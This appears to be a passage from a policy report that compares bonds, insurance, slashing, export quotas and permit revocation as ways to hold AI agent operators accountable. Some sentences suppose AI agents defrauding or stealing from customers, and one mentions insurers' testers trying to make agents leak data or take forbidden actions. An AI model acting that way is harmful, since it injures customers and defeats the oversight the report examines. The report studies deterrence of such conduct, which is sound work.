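Even the new minimums fall far short, and they may not last. Operators with older statewide bonds originally had until June 2026 to comply, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year. The same month, the bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau argues that large bonds tie up capital and that many small operators cannot get them at a reasonable price because sureties want heavy collateral. It concedes that smaller bonds could weaken the incentive to clean up, but says it can raise the amount for risky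 operators when it reviews each bond, at least every five years. It has tightened those reviews and now wants full coverage from operators with more than half their wells idle. However, the bureau already had the power to ask for more before 2024 and seldom used it.

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* puts the public's exposure under the proposal at $6.2 billion. That is an upper limit, the shortfall if every operator on federal land abandoned its wells. In April 2019 the bureau listed only 296 orphaned wells (those with no solvent owner and too small a bond) out of more than 96,000. But 89 of those had been added since July 2017, and the bill for a well that is still producing may not come due for decades.

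### Self-bonds and bankruptcy

Coal companies have had an even easier option. Federal law lets states accept a "self-bond", in which a company with strong enough finances only promises to pay. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), regulators held about $10.2 billion in assurances for coal mines in 2017, including $1.2 billion in self-bonds. A self-bond adds nothing to what a company can lose, so including it in the formula for the minimum bond counts the company's existing assets twice.

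A company could self-bond for up to a quarter of its net worth, but a state regulator might not know how much it had already self-bonded in other states. The tests for self-bonding also relied on past financial accounts. Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them.

In 2015 Wyoming's regulator anticipated trouble and ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond. The company went bankrupt without doing so. The regulator then let it keep mining without a valid bond, reasoning that the company was more likely to pay for the clean-up if the mine stayed open. About 17 months after the order, the company replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement. Wyoming did not lose the money, but it had no good way to enforce its demand, because a regulator usually wants a bigger bond when the company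 is least able to provide one. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds and noted that Congress had not done so by February 2026.

Coal companies may insure themselves against miners' claims for black lung benefits if they post collateral. When Alpha Natural Resources, James River Coal and Patriot Coal went bankrupt, their collateral covered only 3 per cent of what they owed, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020), who were summarising another GAO report. The remaining $865 million in liabilities passed to a federal trust fund.

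Bonds did better where regulators calculated them mine by mine. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. The money was enough in about 52 per cent of cases and too little in 22 per cent, and regulators did not yet know about the rest. These figures exclude bond pools, in which companies share some of the cost. Shortfalls commonly arose because the operator had departed from its mining plan or caused unexpected water pollution.

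For AI, even 52 per cent may be optimistic. Every mine and well will eventually need cleaning up, so the regulator is estimating a cost that is certain to arise. Officials in one field office allow $10 for each foot of a well's depth. Nobody has a comparable rule for an AI agent, which may never do any harm or may do a million dollars' worth in an afternoon. Mines and wells also stay where they are, so an inspector can measure them years later.

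### Whether bonds changed behaviour

Most of this record concerns who paid, but *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether financial requirements make companies more careful. It studies oil and gas producers in Texas, where a law passed in 2001 made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. The American Economic Association describes the law as requiring producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, with premiums that reflected each producer's finances and safety record.

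Small drillers reacted most strongly, as would be expected if they had been taking risks they could not pay for. Their environmental results improved substantially and they produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some costly production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good. These results are close to what Shavell's theory predicts. The requirement worked partly by pushing out weak companies, which supporters would consider its purpose but small drillers would object to.

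Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports that the number of abandoned wells in Texas rose 37 per cent in a year, to more than 12,000 in April 2026. Julie Range of the reform group Commission Shift attributes the increase to owners selling old wells to ever smaller companies. This suggests that companies found another way to avoid cleanup costs, but it does not contradict Boomhower, who compared behaviour before and after a law.

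Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found evidence of this across the United States. Companies often sell low-revenue wells, and those wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. The wells produce about as much after the sale as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* estimates that plugging a well costs $20,000 to $180,000. A nearly exhausted well can therefore be worth less than nothing to a company that expects to stay solvent, though it may still be worth something to one that doesn't.

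An AI operator could avoid liability by transferring a risky agent to a company with no assets. A registry could refuse to record the transfer until the new owner had posted its own bond. On federal land, earlier owners remain liable for clean-up duties that arose before the sale. A similar rule for AI would discourage operators from selling to a shell company.

### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum, the blockchain on which many digital tokens run, has the largest system of automatic forfeiture. Its validators, the computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, must each lock up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. By late 2025 their owners had deposited about 35 million ether, worth roughly $100 billion.

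The network slashes a validator for only a few faults:

- signing two different blocks for the same time slot;
- casting two different votes for the same checkpoint;
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to contradicting its own account of the chain's history.

In each case the proof is two conflicting messages signed by the validator. Any computer can verify the signatures and the conflict, so the network needs no witness, judge or appeal. A validator that reports the fault gets a small reward, much as Becker and Stigler proposed for people who catch offenders.

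The network immediately takes a small part of the deposit and begins removing the validator, which takes about 36 days. Halfway through, it takes a second penalty:

second penalty = deposit × 3 × (stake slashed around the same time ÷ total stake)

The penalty cannot exceed the deposit. If validators with 1 per cent of the stake commit faults at about the same time, each loses 3 per cent of its deposit. If a third of the stake is at fault, each loses its whole deposit. A lone offender loses very little because a single fault is probably a mistake and can do little damage to the network, while simultaneous faults by thousands of validators may be an attack.

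This idea would suit AI agents, because a thousand copies of one agent are likely to fail in the same way at the same time. A penalty that grew with the number of copies at fault would discourage operators from running copies they had not tested. But it would also penalize unconnected companies that used the same faulty model, so the rule would have to separate the developer's mistakes from the operators'.

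By September 2025 Ethereum had slashed fewer than 500 validators, out of more than a million then active. Most cases seem to have been accidents. Typically, an operator runs a backup machine with the same key as the main one, so both sign messages under one identity. In September 2025 Ethereum slashed about 40 validators in a single day after errors by the companies running them.

Such a low rate may mean that slashing deters attacks, but it doesn't prove it, because validators have other reasons to be honest. They earn a steady income for it, and owners of ether would lose money if an attack made it worthless. The count also includes only faults that software can prove. A validator that leaves out someone's transactions keeps its stake, because the transactions might have arrived late. A validator that goes offline loses a little income, but the network does not slash it.

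Most complaints about an AI agent are of this less provable kind. A program can confirm that an agent signed two contradictory promises, spent more than its limit or missed a deadline, but not that it gave bad legal advice, because someone has to decide what good advice would have been. Slashing therefore works well for breaches of an agent's formal permissions but poorly for negligence.

### Agent standards and the missing disputes

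Two draft standards are a step towards deposits of this kind for AI agents. Gatta and colleagues trace them to x402, a system launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and computing over the web. ERC-8004, proposed that August, sets up three public registers on Ethereum and similar blockchains, for agents' identities, ratings and checks of their work. ERC-8183 followed in February 2026 and handles payment for a job.

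Suppose a client hires an agent under ERC-8183 to translate a report for $50. The client puts the money in escrow, the agent submits the translation, and an evaluator named in advance decides whether the agent gets the $50 or the client gets it back. The escrow releases the money automatically, but the evaluator has to judge the translation's quality, and that decision is final within the standard. The core standard has no bond, but developers have begun adding one.

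Both standards were running on several blockchains by September 2026. The registers are growing, but hardly anyone uses the parts meant to hold agents to account. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) relays a participant's report that a ledger with 96,475 registered agents had twelve requests to resolve disputes, or about one for every 8,000 agents. Another participant checked their own system and found that only one of 233 entries recording decisions cited a verdict. Moonbeam, a start-up in the same group as the second participant's system, concludes that people skip verification when it is optional.

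That is probably right, though the first figure is second-hand and has other explanations. Registering an agent is cheap, so many of the 96,475 may never have done a job that could lead to a dispute. Either way, the standards have produced almost no evidence on whether deposits improve agents' conduct.

### Who should get a forfeited bond

The designs under discussion for ERC-8183 would destroy, or "burn", a forfeited bond. Moonbeam wants the bond to go to the victim instead, up to the amount of damage the evaluator finds. It argues that burning the bond punishes the provider but leaves the customer uncompensated. Customers who could count on repayment could also hire agents they knew nothing about, and the cap would stop anyone from profiting from being harmed. Moonbeam has a product to sell and had not yet launched its own escrow contracts when it made this argument, but the case for compensation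 is good. Mining regulators already use forfeited bonds to repair the damage.

The advantage of burning a forfeited bond is that nobody gains from a false claim. If the money goes to whoever complains, an operator that expects to lose a $1,000 bond could have another identity under its control complain first and collect it. Moonbeam's cap prevents this only if the evaluator recognizes the claim as false, and a dishonest evaluator, like the host in the simulated town, could approve it anyway.

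The cap creates a second problem if the provider gets the rest of the bond back. Suppose an agent steals $100 from each of four customers and only one can prove it. The agent repays $100 and keeps $300. To deter the theft, the forfeiture would have to exceed $400. It would be sensible to pay the victim the proven $100 and take a further penalty that goes to neither the victim nor the provider. The network could burn this penalty or put it in a fund for victims of agents that had no bond. Ethereum burns most of what it slashes, but a validator's fault has no single victim to compensate.

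### The market for AI insurance

Most companies that use AI already have liability insurance, and some insurers have been removing AI from it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause, excluding claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies such as those that protect company directors. AIG and Great American also asked regulators in 2025 to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said then that it had no plans to use them.

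Specialist insurers have begun to offer the missing cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. This works because the insurer and the customer can agree on a test beforehand, which makes the loss almost as easy to verify as a fault on Ethereum.

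The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks a customer's controls, and testers try to make its agents leak data, invent facts or take actions they should not. Testers repeat this at least every three months because agents change, and insurers can use the results to set their terms. The results also let insurers observe how much care customers take, which Shavell's model requires to keep insurance from making customers careless.

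AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Both amounts are small compared with the largest claims, such as the copyright case brought by authors that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion.

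Insurers negotiate most prices privately and have few past claims to base them on. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the insurer needs $100,000 a year to break even. If the real chance is 5 per cent, it needs $500,000, but several years could pass before a claim reveals the mistake. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, the underwriter lost far more from misjudging risk than from charging a thin margin.

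Insurers worry even more about many losses at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses. Thousands of fires rarely start on the same day, but a fault in one AI model could harm many of the businesses that use it at the same time. An insurer can protect itself by setting a low limit on each policy and capping the number of customers it covers per model, but victims then bear the rest of the losses from a shared failure.

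So far there seems to be no evidence that insurance has made AI systems safer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incidents at insured and uninsured companies, and such a comparison could easily mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. Boomhower avoided that problem by studying a requirement that applied to careful and careless drillers alike. Few such requirements exist for AI outside special cases such as driverless cars, for which California requires proof of $5 million in cover. Until lawmakers require more AI operators to carry insurance, the companies most likely to cause harm can go without it.

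## The record of limits on AI chip exports

No government appears to have used a compute quota to punish misconduct. The closest equivalent is American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials decide which chips may go to which countries and companies, and sometimes how many. The controls are meant to protect national security, so their record is better evidence on whether a government can limit compute than on whether limits make operators behave.

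### A cap that never applied

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. The rule put each country in one of three groups, which determined how many chips it could have. It measured chip quantities in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

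| Destination | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | No cap |
| Most other countries | India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

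The cap of 50,000 H100s per country was generous. A country that put all of them into one training run at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about ten months to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If each chip could run 20 agents, the same chips could run a million agents at once. The cap would have kept most countries from overtaking the largest American developers, but it would hardly have constrained an operator whose agents cheat customers.

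Small orders did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty such buyers, perhaps secretly under one owner, could together import in one year as many chips as the cap allowed their country in three.

The rule also let data-centre operators apply for approval as "validated end users". An operator based in the United States or a close ally could get one approval to build in most of the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator based in the middle group could apply for a separate approval to install up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Approved operators had to meet security standards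 and report to the Commerce Department, which could withdraw its approval. The scheme combined a quota with a revocable credential, and an operator that broke the conditions could have lost its supply of new chips.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The law firm Steptoe dates the announcement to 13 May, two days before exporters were due to start complying. Some provisions for approved operators would not have applied until January 2026. The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from the industry and American allies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally cancelled the rule in November 2026 and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

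Nobody knows whether officials could have kept a running total of the chips in more than a hundred countries, or how many buyers would have split their orders to stay under the exemption. There is also no evidence on whether the department would have been willing to remove a large operator from its list.

### Licences for China and the Gulf

The Trump administration has mostly relied on individual licences. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class.

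The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.

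That last condition is a quota, but it depends on American demand. Nvidia can send China up to half as many H200s as it sells at home. If it sells another 200,000 at home, the limit for China rises by 100,000, even if a Chinese buyer has misused the chips it already has. The 25 per cent fee does not depend on the buyer's conduct either, because unlike a bond, it is never returned. An official can refuse the buyer's next licence, but only if they hear about the misuse and are free to act on it.

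There is reason to doubt that officials have had this freedom. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). When the bureau tightened its rules in November 2026, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

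Outsiders can rarely check export licence decisions, because the government normally keeps applications confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records for China in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that officials had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. All three are on a Pentagon list of firms allegedly linked to the Chinese military.

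Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. According to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that shipments had ended. At about $31,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2025, that quarter's sales come to fewer than 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. An estimate of China's compute based on the approvals would therefore have been far too high.

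Chips for the Gulf states need licences too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. The bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export rules.

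### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in 2014.

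The November rule's licence requirement, which applies above a threshold of about 760 H100s, also covers chips that went abroad before the rule existed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. But a Chinese company could apparently stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would have trouble training one large model on such scattered chips, but it could run many agents on them.

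The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau reasons that these do not pose the same threat. That may be true, but chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and a provider that cannot see its customer's code may not be able to tell which job they are doing.

### How many chips get through

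*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on press reports, online listings and court cases.

A later figure is compatible with the median. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $31,000 each, that would be about 32,000 chips, or nearly 130,000 a year. Many were newer, more expensive models, so the real number was probably lower.

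Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100s and H200s. At the same price per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024 alone. Prosecutors alleged that workers linked to the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In a Florida case announced a month earlier, they accused four people of sending 400 older chips to China through Southeast Asia, using a company that posed as a real-estate business.

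The largest suspected case is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips without a licence or false labels because, on paper, it was not Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, gives the sequence of events. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers yet, and at the end of the year it had 5.7 million dollars in cash and 33 million in assets.

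Megaspeed was in a similar position to the operator with 10,000 dollars whose agent could do a million dollars of harm. It was handling goods worth many times what it could lose, and a change of owner was enough to alter its legal position. Nvidia's certificate put none of Megaspeed's money at risk, but a bond might have. If buyers had to deposit 5 per cent of their chips' value and could lose it if the chips went missing, a two-billion-dollar order would have required a deposit of 100 million dollars, about three times everything Megaspeed owned. Lenders might still have supplied the money, as they did for the chips, but they would have had a reason to ask where the chips were going.

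Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers had been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States has blacklisted Inspur, but its export controls do not stop anyone from selling chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and wrote that "no company alone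 can stop smuggling". Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and favours tighter controls, considers that number the most important thing the hearings failed to establish. Its absence also shows how far the United States is from being able to enforce a quota on chips.

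As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported AI chips. Sellers would have to report any chips they learned had been diverted. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

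Location checks would help against the Texas scheme, because those chips were bound for China, but not against a Chinese company that secretly controlled a data centre in Malaysia and left the chips there.

### Whether the controls reduced China's compute

Despite the smuggling, China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

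This compares only two buildings, and China could have spread its chips over more sites than the United States has. A Huawei site also doesn't show how many smuggled Nvidia chips are running elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government would need something like know-your-customer checks to know how China uses its compute. Still, the figure agrees with the national totals above, in which China had about a seventh as much compute as the United States.

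The controls probably explain much, but not all, of the gap. American companies have also spent more on data centres than anyone else, and presumably would have done so without the controls. The best evidence that the controls matter is that Chinese companies applied for millions of chips as soon as the United States was willing to consider it. They probably would not have applied if they could get all the chips they wanted from smugglers or Huawei.

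### The argument about domestic chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls hurt American companies and create a protected market for Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that cannot count on buying from Nvidia has to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which makes those chips more useful to the next developer. Huang made a version of this case to the Senate, writing that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds.

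Some evidence suggests that the switch to Chinese chips is happening. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions, though the executive has an obvious interest in saying so.

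Defenders of the controls usually reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began, and that wanting one is not enough to build it. The United States also restricts high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which together put it about 200 times ahead. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should narrow to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving it about 100 times ahead overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, Epoch AI expects it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

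According to a Council on Foreign Relations article on China's chip deficit, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

This reply is convincing for the next few years, but both forecasts concentrate on Huawei, and China has other chipmakers. The critics are also concerned with a longer period. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to compensate for its older manufacturing methods, and the first of its AI chips to do so is not due until 2030. If that works, the controls will have gained time but also created a stronger competitor, and a later quota will be harder to enforce because the United States will no longer control most of the supply.

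### Whether they slowed capability

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the controls are meant to limit China's AI, so showing that China has fewer chips doesn't prove that they work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States owned far more compute. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

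That lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Scher and colleagues cite threefold yearly progress in algorithms. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would reach the same capability about 21 months later, if nothing else differed. Chinese developers may have shortened the delay by renting chips abroad, learning from published research, or training on the outputs of American models. They can also concentrate their chips on a few projects, since one training run uses only a small part of a country's supply.

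The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody can observe what they would have built without them. Epoch AI argues that Chinese chips put developers at a disadvantage because their software is unstable and poorly documented, and that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. The shortage may matter more after training, because a company with few chips can still build a good model but cannot run as many copies. RAND expects the American advantage to matter most at this stage, since the economic benefits depend on how widely people can use AI. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator worried about an operator running thousands of agents.

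### Whether anyone became more accountable

The controls have made exporters and resellers more accountable. They can go to prison for smuggling, and Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. The controls don't do the same for the people who run AI systems, because Chinese developers need a licence and American ones can buy as many chips as they can afford, regardless of whether they have harmed anyone.

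Export controls give a buyer little reason to be careful about what its agents do once it has the chips. If a licensed Chinese cloud company's customers used H200s to run a million-dollar fraud, the company would have broken the export rules only if it had served customers it was required to exclude. It would keep the chips either way, and with 150,000 of them it could operate for years without another licence.

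## Permits, fines and recall powers in force

The United States uses export licences to control who may buy chips, regardless of what the buyer's AI agents do afterwards. California's permits for driverless cars depend much more on conduct. A company must show it can pay for injuries its cars cause, and it can lose its permit if the cars are unsafe or it misleads officials. The state has applied both a financial guarantee and a revocable credential to the same AI system, and it has used its power to revoke.

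### Five million dollars of cover

The California Code of Regulations requires a company that wants to test driverless cars to prove that it could pay $5 million in court judgments for deaths, injuries and damaged property. The company can buy insurance, obtain a surety bond or get a certificate of self-insurance. A cash deposit does not count as a bond. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), treats the proof for commercial service as separate from the proof for testing. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026 that still allow all three forms of proof, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

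To insure itself, a company needs audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years. Self-insurance has the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond, because it adds nothing to what the company can lose. A start-up's net worth may also collapse after a bad accident, when the victims need the money.

The surety bond is narrower than the bonds in the economic models. Under the DMV's draft, the surety pays if the company fails to pay a final court judgment after a collision. The company does not forfeit the bond for lying to an official or ignoring a permit condition. The bond is meant to compensate victims, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of losing the permit.

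The $5 million requirement is also a flat sum, a flaw it shares with blanket bonds for oil wells. A company with ten test cars has to show the same amount as one with thousands of robotaxis.

### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

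Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran without a valid permit.

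California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons for suspending Cruise's permits: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV would reinstate the permits only when Cruise had met the DMV's requirements.

The fines came later and were small:

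- The state's utilities commission imposed its maximum, which Claims Journal (2024) gives as $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, or $112,500.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, as Chapman reported in *NHTSA* (2024).
- Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 for giving that regulator a false record. U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* explains that prosecutors deferred the case for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

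Together these fines come to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, according to Fortune (2024), so the fines were about 0.02 per cent of its investment. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, so a single accident cost more than the $5 million guarantee.

Losing the permits was far more serious. The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and never regained a California permit to run cars without a driver. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, blaming long development times, high costs and growing competition (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). The suspension was therefore not the only cause, but more than a year without driverless service in San Francisco must have made those costs harder to justify.

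### A narrower penalty for Waymo

The DMV had worried about Cruise before the accident. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could formally penalise Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit. It considered these penalties too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV had only ever acted against two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021.

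California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced lesser penalties. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

The California DMV used the new powers against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, about six months later. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

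The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Nobody was hurt and no cars collided. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. Until then, it can carry passengers on city streets. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which California had no power to require (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

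A limited ban also does less damage if the company's product is mostly good. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is roughly right, taking all its cars off the road would have put many passengers into more dangerous ones. But the figure covers all kinds of road, and does not show that Waymo is safer than human drivers in freeway construction zones.

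### Why California could act quickly

The DMV acted six days after the Highway 101 incident. It knew who operated the cars, and the cars were easy to see. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions a popular video another driver took of the Waymo car trying to pass the patrol. By contrast, an AI agent that cheats its customers does so in private, and each victim may know only about their own loss.

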